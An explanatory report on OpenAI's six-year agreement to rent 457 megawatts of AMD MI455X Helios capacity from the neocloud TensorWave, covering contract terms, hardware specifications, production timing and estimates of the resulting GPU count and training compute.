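# OpenAI's six-year agreement with TensorWave for 457 megawatts of AMD computing capacity

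## What OpenAI and TensorWave agreed

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has agreed to rent 457 megawatts of computing capacity for six years from TensorWave, a Las Vegas cloud company that runs only AMD hardware. AMD is an American chip designer and Nvidia's main challenger in AI chips. TensorWave announced the agreement on 16 November 2026. The companies may have signed it earlier, but neither has made the signing date public.

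TensorWave announced the main terms, and Dina (2026) reported them the same day in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. The capacity will run on AMD's Instinct MI455X, a GPU (the type of chip that does most of the calculation in training and running AI models). TensorWave is designing the sites for the AMD Helios rack, a cabinet of 72 of these GPUs linked to work as one system. Ethernet, the networking standard also used in ordinary offices, will connect the racks. There will be several sites, all in the United States, with OpenAI as the only tenant. TensorWave expects the first capacity to come online in the first half of 2027 and all of it by early 2028.

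Both dates are expectations. Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026), a commentary that relies on other press accounts, notes that nobody has said how large the first phase is. TensorWave could therefore meet the 2027 date by switching on one small hall in June and still have nearly all of the 457 megawatts to deliver over the following eight months or so.

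### What a neocloud sells

TensorWave is what people in the industry call a neocloud, a cloud company built mainly to rent out chips for AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out AI chips, but alongside databases, storage and many other services. A neocloud offers little besides GPUs already running in a building with power, cooling, a fast network and people to repair them. Small customers rent a few GPUs by the hour, while a customer of OpenAI's size rents whole data halls for years, often signing the contract before the halls are built.

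A neocloud's chips often sit in a data center that another company owns. *Coreweave Helios*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes one such site in Texas (unrelated to AMD's Helios rack). Galaxy owns the site, a former cryptocurrency mine, while CoreWeave, a larger neocloud than TensorWave, owns the chips. OpenAI is possibly using them. TensorWave had planned a similar arrangement. *Foley Advises TensorWave in $6.5 Billion AI Data Center Lease* (2026), a notice from TensorWave's lawyers, describes a lease under which Fermi, a Texas developer, would provide a finished building for TensorWave to fill with AMD GPUs. That lease has since ended.

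OpenAI is buying only the top layer. It pays for working computers, and TensorWave has to find the buildings, the electricity and the chips.

On a shared cloud, one customer's heavy traffic can slow down another's work, and everyone has to use the equipment on offer. A sole tenant avoids this and can specify the racks, the network and the cooling. In exchange, as Nexithon Technologies observes, it depends on its supplier and on a construction schedule, besides paying for the capacity. OpenAI accepted the same trade-off in its March 2025 contract with CoreWeave, which CoreWeave (2025) described as being for "dedicated compute capacity".

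### Why the unit is the megawatt

A megawatt is a million watts and measures the rate at which energy is used. The 457 megawatts is how much electricity the computers can draw at any moment. It doesn't directly measure how many chips there are or how much they can calculate, but AI companies still quote capacity this way. OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) describes a much larger agreement, for 4.5 gigawatts, or 4,500 megawatts.

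Data center capacity is often measured in megawatts because a building can't add more racks once it has used up its electricity supply. Builders also have to choose the electrical and cooling equipment long before the chips arrive, sometimes before the customer has picked the chips. GPU counts are a poor basis for comparison, since a new GPU does several times the work of one that is three years old and draws more power.

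The drawback is that megawatts measure the electrical power supplied to computers rather than their computing power. Epoch AI lists CoreWeave's Texas site at 132 megawatts and estimates that its computing power equals that of 160,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If CoreWeave used the same 132 megawatts to run more efficient chips, the site's computing power would rise without any change in its megawatts.

TensorWave's 457 megawatts are IT capacity, meaning the electrical power available to the computers themselves. A Chinese news flash from the day of the announcement, 每经网's *TensorWave与OpenAI签署六年协议，将提供457兆瓦AMD AI算力基础设施* (2026), gives the figure in those terms, and Nexithon Technologies interprets it the same way. A data center's total draw, called facility power, is typically about 1.3 times its IT capacity, because the data center also runs pumps, chillers and fans and loses some electricity in transformers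 and backup batteries.

At that ratio, TensorWave's sites would need about 594 megawatts, 137 more than the headline 457. This is an estimate, and the true ratio depends on the climate and the cooling design. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) describes 8 "IT-gigawatts" of computing on 10 gigawatts of power, a ratio of 1.25. At 1.25, TensorWave would need about 571 megawatts.

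The abandoned Fermi lease covered 222 megawatts of what Foley & Lardner called "total facility power". Dividing by 1.3 converts that to about 171 megawatts of IT capacity, or 37% of the 457 megawatts OpenAI has ordered. Comparing 222 directly with 457 would mix the two measures and put the share at almost half.

### An AMD-only cloud

Nvidia's chips dominate the AI market, and most neoclouds build on them. TensorWave's founders chose AMD instead. Darrick Horton, the chief executive and a co-founder, said in an interview for SiliconANGLE's *AI cloud strategy drives TensorWave's approach* (2026) that they did so because AMD was "the only credible challenger" and because a company that runs a single make of hardware can learn to run it more reliably than one that supports several. SiliconANGLE's video studio was a paid media partner of the AMD event where Horton was speaking, so the setting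 was friendly.

TensorWave was the first public cloud to deploy AMD's MI300X, and it has since added two successors, the MI325X and the MI355X. Converge Digest's *TensorWave Raises $100M for Liquid-Cooled AMD GPU Cloud* (2025) reported that the company was deploying 8,192 MI325X GPUs in what TensorWave claimed was the world's largest liquid-cooled AMD cluster.

Futuriom's *TensorWave Scores $350 Million to Advance Its AMD Cloud* (2026) argues that TensorWave's closeness to AMD gives it a head start on new AMD products. It also says that developers long criticized ROCm, the software that programs use to run on AMD's GPUs, as well behind Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. It adds that AMD has since overhauled ROCm and that large deals with OpenAI and Meta have helped validate the progress. OpenAI's deal is weaker evidence of that progress, however, because OpenAI has a financial interest in AMD's success.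 If AMD ships late or its software disappoints, TensorWave has no Nvidia machines to offer instead.

The OpenAI contract covers about thirteen times TensorWave's current capacity, which is about 35 megawatts according to Nexithon Technologies. TensorWave employs 225 people and expects to have more than 1,000 by the end of 2027.

### What each side gets

The obvious gain for OpenAI is more computing capacity while its largest projects are slow to arrive. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, reported in September that both companies were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts to use while gigawatt projects were delayed. Matching 457 megawatts would take about 15 to 23 sites of that size. None of TensorWave's capacity comes online before 2027, so it will not relieve this autumn's shortage.

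OpenAI also gets a supplier that does not depend on Nvidia, without having to buy the machines. According to Nexithon Technologies, OpenAI commits to the capacity, while TensorWave buys the GPUs, leases or builds the sites and pays for the power. The deal also advances OpenAI's wider partnership with AMD. Under that agreement, made in October 2025, OpenAI is to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs and can earn AMD shares as it does so. Dina places the TensorWave contract under that partnership and calls TensorWave the first neocloud the partners have publicly named as a provider.

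Having OpenAI as a customer will make landlords and lenders more willing to work with TensorWave, but TensorWave will also depend heavily on OpenAI. If TensorWave built nothing else between now and early 2028, OpenAI would take about 93% of its capacity.

AMD sells the chips and its venture arm owns part of TensorWave, though AMD is not reported to be a party to the contract. All three executives whose statements accompanied the news therefore had something to gain from it. Piotr Tomasik, TensorWave's president and co-founder, said that delivering hundreds of megawatts reliably and quickly "will separate the companies that can support frontier AI from those that cannot". TensorWave has yet to deliver hundreds of megawatts to anyone, so his remark is better read as a description of the test the company now faces. Uday Ruddarraju, whom OpenAI put in charge of its data centers and computing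 in October, said he was "excited to advance our previously announced partnership with AMD". Vamsi Boppana, AMD's senior vice president for AI, called it a "landmark deployment". As Dina quotes them, none of the three gave a performance figure or a price.

### What the companies have not disclosed

The most important undisclosed term is the price. Without it, outsiders cannot work out what OpenAI pays per megawatt, whether AMD capacity is cheaper than Nvidia capacity, or whether the revenue covers TensorWave's costs. Companies often withhold the price of such deals, but some disclose it. CoreWeave valued its March 2025 contract at up to $11.9 billion, and Foley & Lardner valued the Fermi lease at about $6.5 billion over 15 years. CoreWeave was about to list its shares and Fermi's were already listed, whereas TensorWave is private and has no public shareholders to inform. Even a headline price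 would not show who pays for the electricity, a substantial expense over six years.

TensorWave has not named the sites either. Without the locations, outsiders can't independently check whether the buildings exist, whether the local utilities have promised the power or whether the permits are in hand. Those factors are the most likely to change the 2028 date. Epoch AI, for example, builds its timeline for CoreWeave's Texas site from satellite images, regulatory filings, company disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment, and most of that work requires an address.

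The number of GPUs is also missing. It can only be roughly estimated from the megawatts, because network switches, storage and ordinary processors share the same power supply, and an operator may leave some of it unused. A buyer needs the count to work out how large a model it can train or how many users it can serve.

The contract's end date depends on when the six years start. If the whole term began with the announcement, the contract would end in November 2032, and a hall that TensorWave finished in February 2028 would serve OpenAI for four years and nine months, about a fifth less than the headline term. If each block of capacity has its own six-year term starting on delivery, the last would run into early 2034. By then the MI455X will be an old chip. TensorWave has already used three AMD models and is about to install a fourth, so it matters whether the contract allows or requires it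 to replace the hardware during the term, and who would pay.

Penalties for delay matter because a delay is quite plausible. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), a July report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has the phrase "Helios MI455X Production Ramp Hell" in its subtitle, referring to the racks that TensorWave has to install. If AMD delivers late and OpenAI is entitled to compensation, TensorWave would have to pay it or recover it from AMD, and whether it could recover anything depends on a purchase contract that is also private. If OpenAI is entitled to nothing, the dates in the announcement are little more than a plan. The same problem would arise if a utility connected a site six months late, but the utility would be at fault instead of AMD.

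The contract's exit terms determine who loses money if OpenAI needs less computing than it expects. Nexithon Technologies says TensorWave bears that risk, but the public facts don't establish this. Many contracts of this type are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it. Under such terms, OpenAI would bear the risk of idle machines for as long as it stayed solvent, and TensorWave's main risk would be that OpenAI failed to pay. If OpenAI can cancel early or scale back, TensorWave could have to find another customer for several hundred megawatts of aging AMD equipment built to OpenAI's specification. Doubts about OpenAI's ability to pay have some basis, since Axios reports that Nvidia guaranteed part of the financing for the Ohio data center.

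## The AMD chips and racks TensorWave will install

AMD launched the MI455X chip and the Helios rack on 23 July 2026. TensorWave (2026) announced the same day that it was adopting both, almost four months before it named OpenAI as the customer. Helios is AMD's first system in which a whole rack works as one computer.

### The MI455X

A GPU calculates with large blocks of numbers at once. Many of those numbers are a model's parameters, the values it learned in training. The GPU has to fetch them from memory before it can use them, so it can sit idle if the memory is slow.

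The MI455X, which TensorWave has announced it will install, has 432 gigabytes of HBM4, a fast type of memory stacked beside the processor. The memory is in 12 stacks, according to *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026). The MI450X, which AMD introduced on 12 November, has the same computing core and memory speed but only eight stacks, or 288 gigabytes.

AMD (2025) listed the memory speed as 19.6 terabytes per second while the chip was still in development, and older descriptions use that figure. AMD now lists 23.3 terabytes per second, 19% more. ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive* (2026) calls this the biggest change from the original plan. It gives the increase as about 21%, apparently because it compares AMD's rounded totals for a whole rack.

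The extra speed helps most when a model is answering users. A chatbot writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the GPU has to read the parameters again for each one. The MI455X needs about 18.5 milliseconds to read its entire memory. If a model filled that memory and used every parameter for every token, a single user could get at most 54 tokens a second, however fast the processor was. At the older speed, the limit would have been 45.

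Operators get more output from each chip by answering many users in the same pass, since the chip reads the parameters once for all of them. Each conversation needs its own memory, so a GPU with more memory can serve more people at once or handle longer documents. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which raises the limit on how fast the chip can generate text.

AMD rates the MI455X at 40.3 petaflops, or 40.3 million billion calculations a second, with 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so it is imprecise, but it needs half the memory of an 8-bit number and the chip processes it about twice as fast. That suits a finished model, which can often tolerate some rounding. Training usually needs more precise numbers because it adjusts the parameters in very small steps, so the more relevant figure there is the 8-bit one, about 20 petaflops, or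 the lower 16-bit one.

These are theoretical peaks, which assume that the chip's arithmetic units are always busy. Real programs achieve less, partly because they wait for data. That may become a bigger problem with the MI455X. AMD (2026) lists its peak low-precision speed as more than four times that of the MI355X, the newest GPU TensorWave already runs, but its memory bandwidth as only 2.9 times as high. Software that already spends much of its time waiting for memory will speed up by closer to three times than four.

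### Seventy-two GPUs in one rack

A Helios rack contains 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and one ordinary server processor, and six more trays of network switches. AMD's figures for the whole rack match what 72 of its GPUs should provide:

| | One MI455X | 72 of them, multiplied out | AMD's figure for the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 capacity | 432 gigabytes | 31.1 terabytes | 31 terabytes |
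| HBM4 speed | 23.3 terabytes/second | 1,678 terabytes/second | 1,670 terabytes/second |
| Peak 4-bit calculation | 40.3 petaflops | 2.90 exaflops | 2.9 exaflops |
| Peak 8-bit calculation | about 20 petaflops | about 1.44 exaflops | 1.4 exaflops |

An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops. AMD's rack figures match its GPU figures because they add up the GPUs' peak performance, without allowing for the time GPUs spend communicating.

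A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, needs about a terabyte of memory. That is too much for one MI455X but only about 3% of a rack's memory. An operator could keep several copies of the model in a rack, or one copy and the data for a very large number of conversations.

Training takes far more memory, because the system also has to store a correction for each parameter and a running record of past corrections. A common method uses around 16 bytes per parameter in total. At that rate, one rack could hold the parameters, corrections and running record for a model of about 1.9 trillion parameters, with no room left for intermediate results. A company training a large model would spread the work over many racks anyway, since a single rack would take far too long.

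### The two networks

When a model is split across several GPUs, the GPUs have to exchange results constantly. Helios uses one network for traffic inside the rack and a slower one for traffic between racks.

The network inside the rack runs UALink over Ethernet. UALink is a set of rules that lets one GPU read and write another's memory directly. Each of the 72 GPUs connects to 12 Ethernet switches, and data passes through just one of them to reach any other GPU. The rack uses switches because 72 GPUs form 2,556 pairs, too many to wire together individually. ServeTheHome identifies the switch chips as Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, two to a tray.

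According to AMD, each GPU can exchange up to 3.6 terabytes per second this way, counting both directions. That is less than a sixth of the speed of its own memory. AMD says losing one link reduces bandwidth by about 3%, losing a switch by about 8% and losing a switch tray by about 17%, while the network reroutes traffic automatically. The last two figures are one twelfth and one sixth of the network, so they reflect its design more than experience running it.

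Users notice if this network is slow, because a model split across GPUs may have to pass data between them at every layer, and it can have dozens. A small delay at each layer holds up every token, and adding GPUs makes the problem worse if they spend most of their time waiting for one another's data.

The racks connect to each other over ordinary Ethernet with additions from the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group that adapts the standard to AI. AMD specifies up to three 800-gigabit connections per GPU. Three connections carry 0.6 terabytes per second, counting both directions, which is a sixth of the speed inside the rack. The total for all 72 GPUs in a rack is 43 terabytes per second.

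This second network matters most for training. Typically, each group of GPUs works through different examples, then all the groups combine their corrections before starting the next step. Sending 2 terabytes of corrections out of a rack takes at least 0.09 seconds at the full one-way speed. At a tenth of that speed it takes almost a second, and a training run can have hundreds of thousands of steps. Programmers can hide part of the delay by sending data while the GPUs calculate. But one faulty connection can keep thousands of GPUs waiting, and programmers can't do much about that, so a company training a model cares about the slowest link as well as the average.

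TensorWave has said its Helios systems will use both of these networks, but other buyers may choose differently. Morgan (2026), in *Microsoft Taps AMD For At Scale AI CPU And GPU Clusters*, wrote in July that it was unclear which rules Microsoft would use inside its racks. Since Microsoft is buying Helios to run finished models, Microsoft's choice could affect how easily OpenAI moves software between its suppliers.

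### Power, cooling and the building

One Helios rack needs cooling for up to 245 kilowatts of heat, a figure ServeTheHome attributes to AMD. *Reference Design 121*, a building plan from the electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric, allows for up to 246 kilowatts per rack. The two figures measure nearly the same thing, because almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. They may well share a source, in which case the second adds little confirmation.

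AMD's chip specifications are roughly consistent with a maximum of 246 kilowatts per rack. Each MI455X can draw up to 2,500 watts, so a rack's 72 GPUs can use 180 kilowatts. That leaves about 65 kilowatts for server processors, switches, network cards and losses in the power supplies. A rack with light traffic will draw less than these maximums, and the average depends on what OpenAI runs. If nothing else shared the supply, 457 megawatts would power roughly 1,850 racks at 246 kilowatts each.

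A rack is 120 centimeters wide and, at full power, uses about as much electricity as 200 average American homes. Air can't practically remove that much heat from such a small space, so Helios pumps 385 liters of liquid a minute through cold plates and pipes that touch the hot parts. If the liquid behaves like water, it leaves the rack about 9 degrees Celsius warmer than it entered.

AMD says the liquid captures about 89% of the heat. The other 11%, about 27 kilowatts at full power, goes into the room. Many older data centers planned for less heat than that from a whole rack, so TensorWave will need substantial air cooling as well as a liquid system. It has some experience with liquid cooling from its 2025 cluster, though those GPUs were less powerful.

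The unusual width comes from Open Rack Wide, a design Meta published in October 2025 through the Open Compute Project, a group in which companies share data center designs. It is twice as wide as the group's previous standard. AMD adopted it because the extra width spreads the weight over more floor and gives technicians more room to work. Technicians can pull out one tray without draining the coolant or shutting down the other 23, which is useful at a site with hundreds of racks, where parts fail often.

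The racks don't fit a floor laid out for narrower cabinets, and few older halls have pipes, pumps and power lines that can handle the loads. Tom's Hardware's *AMD touts Instinct MI430X, MI440X, and MI455X AI accelerators* concludes that Helios is for modern AI data centers. But Schneider Electric offers a 6.2-megawatt version of its plan for existing buildings, as well as a 10.4-megawatt version for new ones. TensorWave could therefore use older sites, though it would have to rebuild much of their power and cooling first.

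Helios is also a reference design, meaning AMD provides the blueprint and other manufacturers sell the finished racks. TensorWave will presumably buy from one or more of them, so a delay in building the racks could hold up its sites even if AMD delivers the chips on time.

### AMD's comparison with Nvidia

The main alternative to Helios is Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, also a rack of 72 GPUs. AMD (2026) claimed at the July launch that Helios has 15% more peak 4-bit computing, 50% more memory and 6% more memory bandwidth, and produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar. AMD is comparing its product with its largest competitor's, and the comparisons vary a great deal in quality.

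The memory claim is the most solid, since it compares two published capacities. The computing claim depends on which Nvidia figure is used. Chip companies often publish a "dense" peak speed, which counts every calculation, and a higher peak for work where the chip can skip some calculations. AMD compared its chip with Nvidia's dense figure. That is fair for work where skipping doesn't help, but AMD's lead could shrink or disappear where it does.

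Amir (2026), in *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute*, accepts that Helios leads Nvidia in memory for the whole rack, but in computing only for individual GPUs. But both racks have 72 GPUs, so a 15% lead in peak speed per GPU should also be a 15% lead per rack. The disagreement probably comes from different peak figures for Nvidia.

The claim about tokens per dollar matters most to a buyer, but it is the weakest. AMD estimated the speed of both racks on a single model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with long questions and fairly long answers, then divided by its own projection of each GPU's hourly rental price. If the two racks were equally fast, AMD could get the same 30% advantage in tokens per dollar by assuming that its GPUs would rent for 23% less. OpenAI's actual cost depends on the undisclosed price in its contract with TensorWave.

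In October, AMD's engineers measured the MI455X running the DeepSeek-R1 model at 21,333 tokens per second per GPU, which AMD describes as up to 30% more than Nvidia's published result for Vera Rubin. They followed the rules of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, but Peddie points out that AMD did not submit the result to MLPerf, whose members can examine one another's entries. The test was also "offline", meaning that the system has all its questions in advance and only total output counts, so a good result doesn't rule out long waits for individual users.

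In July AMD claimed 6% more memory bandwidth than Vera Rubin, but in November it claimed up to 20% more than the configuration it was comparing against, even though the MI455X had not become faster. AMD may have compared it with an Nvidia system whose memory ran below the speed in Nvidia's specifications. If so, part of the measured lead may not apply to other Vera Rubin racks.

In a convincing test, outsiders would run the same models on both racks, with many users at once and a limit on how long each user waits. OpenAI can run the same test privately because it already has Helios racks.

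### ROCm and code written for Nvidia

The hardware needs AMD's ROCm software, which includes the drivers, the compilers that turn code into instructions for the chip, and libraries of mathematical operations. For Helios, AMD has added software that manages the network inside the rack and monitors power and temperature.

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007. When researchers began training neural networks on GPUs in large numbers a few years later, it was the most practical tool available. They wrote their code for it, others built on that code, and new techniques usually appeared in a CUDA version first. AMD didn't release ROCm, its alternative, until 2016. CUDA officially supports only Nvidia's chips, so a company that wants to switch to other chips has to replace whatever part of its software depends on CUDA.

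The work needed to move software from Nvidia to AMD chips depends on how the software is written. Most AI developers use PyTorch, a free toolkit that passes calculations to either CUDA or ROCm, and code written in PyTorch often moves with few changes. AMD also supports JAX, another such toolkit, and vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving models. Kernels, the short programs that perform the heaviest calculations, are harder to move because engineers tune them to the memory and circuits of a particular chip. A kernel tuned for an Nvidia chip may not run on an AMD chip at all, and a simple translation may run slowly.

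In 2021, OpenAI published Triton, a free programming language for writing kernels without handling every detail of the chip. Triton now works with AMD's GPUs as well as Nvidia's, so engineers can often adjust an existing kernel instead of writing a new one. AMD said in June 2025 that OpenAI was already running GPT models on the MI300X in Microsoft's cloud and helping design the MI400 series, which includes the MI455X.

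Rewriting kernels may cost a small company more than it saves by using cheaper hardware. OpenAI is in a better position because it runs a few models on an enormous number of GPUs, so an improvement to one kernel benefits all of them. It will still need to tune its software for the MI455X, and until it does, it will be paying for computing power it can't fully use.

### Production and shipping

The timing of Helios has been in dispute since early 2026. In February, The Next Platform (2026) quoted a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that samples and small-scale production would come in the second half of 2026. SemiAnalysis expected manufacturing delays to hold back mass production, and the first useful output from customers' racks, which would come only by the second quarter of 2027. AMD denied the report and said Helios was "on target for 2H 2026", according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD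 denies report of MI455X delays*.

At the July launch, AMD said the system was in full production and would ship in the coming months (The Straits Times, *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*, 2026). On 3 November, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that the company had begun shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter. Five customers, including OpenAI, had their first Helios racks online and were running their latest models on them, according to Kovar's *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (2026). Su expected deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter as Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and others began shipping systems. Peddie reports that Supermicro started in early November.

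AMD has therefore met its target of shipping in the second half of the year. The forecast of a slow start may still prove right, because a company can ship many GPUs while only a few complete racks are running. Su did not say how many racks there were, and "first racks" could mean a handful. 박 (2026), in *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장*, cites a Reuters report that Meta was still testing early systems. But SemiAnalysis seems to have been too pessimistic about when customers would first run real work on Helios, unless Su was describing trials.

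TensorWave was not among the five customers Su named. SemiAnalysis expected mass production to begin in a quarter that falls within TensorWave's first deadline, the first half of 2027, so even that slower schedule leaves time for a small first phase. The rest of the order is at greater risk. An analyst on the November call put planned AMD deployments for 2027 at roughly 3 gigawatts. TensorWave's 457 megawatts would be about 15% of that, if both figures measure power in the same way and most of TensorWave's racks arrive that year. TensorWave will compete for racks with Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, which needs them for its own first gigawatt of AMD chips. Su said AMD already knew which data centers its 2027 GPUs were going to, which should help TensorWave if its sites are among them and ready in time.

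## How much computing 457 megawatts provides

The finished sites will probably contain around 120,000 GPUs, with combined peak performance equal to about 1.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Both numbers are estimates based on the power supply and the power each rack needs.

### From megawatts to GPUs

Dividing the IT capacity by the power per rack gives the number of racks, and each rack has 72 GPUs:

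GPUs = 72 × (IT capacity ÷ power per rack)

If each rack draws about 200 kilowatts, 457 megawatts would run 2,285 racks, or about 164,500 GPUs. At 40.3 petaflops per GPU, their combined peak 4-bit performance would be about 6.6 zettaflops, or 6.6 billion trillion calculations a second.

But 200 kilowatts is probably too low. The GPUs alone can use 180, which leaves only 20 for the server processors, switches and everything else in the rack. TensorWave could stay within 200 by capping the power of each GPU, but the GPUs would run somewhat slower. The best available figure is AMD's maximum of 245 kilowatts of heat per rack, which ServeTheHome reported. At 245 kilowatts, the same supply runs about 1,865 racks and 134,000 GPUs, 18% fewer than at 200.

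Storage, ordinary servers and the switches between racks also use some of the 457 megawatts. Epoch AI likewise allows for other hardware when it estimates a cluster's power from its chip count. TensorWave hasn't disclosed the share for this hardware, so the table uses guesses of 10% in the central case and 20% in the low case.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per rack | 245 kilowatts | 245 kilowatts | 200 kilowatts |
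| Share for other machines | 20% | 10% | none |
| Racks | about 1,490 | about 1,680 | 2,285 |
| GPUs | about 107,000 | about 121,000 | about 164,500 |
| 4-bit peak | 4.3 zettaflops | 4.9 zettaflops | 6.6 zettaflops |
| 8-bit peak | 2.2 zettaflops | 2.4 zettaflops | 3.3 zettaflops |

The high case is close to an upper limit because it leaves no power for storage or for the network between racks. The actual amount of computing could fall below the low case if TensorWave keeps part of the supply in reserve.

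All three cases also assume that the 457 megawatts are IT capacity, although Dina writes only of "computing capacity". If that figure is facility power instead, every result would fall by about 23%, and the central case would be 93,000 GPUs.

Fermi, the Texas developer whose lease with TensorWave has ended, said that a building with 222 megawatts of facility power would hold "tens of thousands" of AMD GPUs, which allows a rough check. The building's IT capacity of about 171 megawatts would be enough for about 61,000 GPUs at 200 kilowatts per rack with nothing subtracted, or about 45,000 under the central assumptions. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* uses a default ratio of facility power to IT power of 1.4 for operators other than giants such as Google and Amazon, which would lower the 45,000 figure to about 42,000.

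The method passes, but the test is easy. With nothing subtracted, any rack power from about 125 to 615 kilowatts would give between 20,000 and 99,000 GPUs. Fermi's statement therefore rules out a tenfold error but doesn't show whether 200 or 245 kilowatts is more accurate.

### Why useful work falls short of the peak

OpenAI will get much less computing from the racks than AMD's theoretical peaks, and the first reason is numerical precision. The 4.9 zettaflops in the central case apply only to 4-bit numbers. For training, the 8-bit peak of about 2.4 zettaflops is more relevant. Developers often keep the most sensitive steps at 16 bits or more, which lowers the maximum speed further.

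Time spent waiting for data also reduces output. Large training runs often use 30 to 45% of a chip's 16-bit peak for useful calculation, a share engineers call "utilization". Utilization tends to be lower at 8 bits, because the chip calculates about twice as fast but the network between racks is no faster.

Failures also reduce the amount of useful computing. If each GPU, along with its share of the cables and power supplies, stops a job once every five years on average, a job using 121,000 GPUs stops about every 22 minutes. Training software periodically saves its progress so it can restart from the last saved point. If restarting and repeating lost work take five minutes after each stoppage, the run loses nearly a fifth of its time. Operators can reduce the loss by keeping spare racks ready and saving more often, though spare racks use power and saving takes time.

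Epoch AI says that large AI data centers typically consume 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. Power use differs from computing utilization, since a GPU that is waiting for data can still draw a lot of power. A site could draw 80% of its power capacity while achieving only 30% of its peak computing performance.

### What 90 days of training could achieve

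In the central case, with all the sites complete and working on one model, they would sustain about 0.73 zettaflops if they averaged 30% of their 8-bit peak over the whole run, including time lost to failures. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they would perform about 5.7 × 10²⁷ calculations.

The total depends as much on utilization as on the number of GPUs. It would be 3.8 × 10²⁷ at 20% utilization and 7.6 × 10²⁷ at 40%. Combining the low case with 20% utilization and the high case with 40% gives a range of 3.4 × 10²⁷ to 10.3 × 10²⁷.

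According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. Grok 4 is a 2025 model from Elon Musk's AI company. The 90-day run would be about 11 times as large, and TensorWave's finished sites could repeat Grok 4's training in about eight days. Leading developers rarely publish these totals, so larger runs may already exist, and Grok 4 is too old to represent the frontier of late 2026.

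*Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more current but less certain estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷ calculations for a 2026 frontier model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. The 90-day run would use a little over four times as many calculations, and the sites could match the 2026 model's total in about three weeks.

However, TensorWave doesn't expect to finish until early 2028, so a 90-day run on the complete capacity would end around the middle of that year. The LessWrong post forecasts that training a 2028 model will take about 2 × 10²⁸ calculations, 15 times as many as the 2026 model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth at five times a year since 2020. At that rate, a fifteenfold increase would take about 20 months, so the forecast roughly continues the existing trend. A run of that size would take more than ten months at TensorWave's sites.

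Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) similarly projected that, if the trend held, the largest training run in late 2027 could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, about twice TensorWave's capacity in the central case. OpenAI could train a very large model on these sites alone, but if the projections are right, it would also need other sites to train one of the largest models of 2028.

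OpenAI could also extend a run beyond 90 days. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs. However, a developer then waits longer for the model and commits early to a design that may be out of date by the time training finishes.

Using all the capacity for one training run would be difficult because it will be spread over several sites. GPUs at different sites would have to exchange corrections to the model over long-distance links, which are slower than the network inside a building. Epoch AI says that developers have demonstrated training across several campuses, but only below the frontier scale, and that it remains uncommon. TensorWave hasn't disclosed how far apart its sites are or whether it will connect them for training. If it doesn't connect them, no training run can use more capacity than the largest site has.

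The totals for Grok 4 and the other models probably also leave out much of the computing that went into developing them. Epoch AI uses "training compute" to mean the final run, as it explains in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. Before that run, researchers train many smaller models to test their ideas. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to such experiments. Smaller experiments don't need all the sites to work together, so they would suit TensorWave's capacity well.

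### If OpenAI uses it to serve users

Neither company has disclosed whether the capacity is for training models or serving users. AMD markets the hardware, Helios, for both uses, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. OpenAI could also change the split from week to week, or run more experiments at night, when fewer people are using ChatGPT.

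Tokens are a more useful measure than calculations for serving. If each GPU matched the 21,333 tokens per second that AMD measured on DeepSeek-R1, 121,000 GPUs would produce about 2.6 billion tokens a second. That would be more than 220,000 tokens a day for each of OpenAI's roughly one billion users, or about the length of a long novel.

Real output would be much lower. AMD's test was offline, whereas OpenAI has to answer requests as they arrive and keep some machines free for busy hours. OpenAI's largest models are probably also slower to run than DeepSeek-R1. A model that reasons at length before answering, or an agent that works for hours, can use many tokens on one request. A better estimate would need OpenAI's own measurements on Helios, which it hasn't published.

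### Comparison with the largest data centers

Epoch AI compares sites with different chips by converting their computing power to H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of one H100, which is 1,979 teraflops, or about 2 petaflops. The MI455X peaks at about 20 petaflops, so it counts as roughly ten H100s. TensorWave's capacity comes to about 1.23 million H100-equivalents in the central case, 1.09 million in the low case and 1.67 million in the high case.

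The table compares the central case with CoreWeave's Texas site and the five largest data centers by computing power in Epoch AI's current list. The last column shows computing power divided by IT capacity.

| | IT capacity (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| TensorWave's sites for OpenAI, when complete | 457 | about 1,230,000 | 2,690 |
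| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
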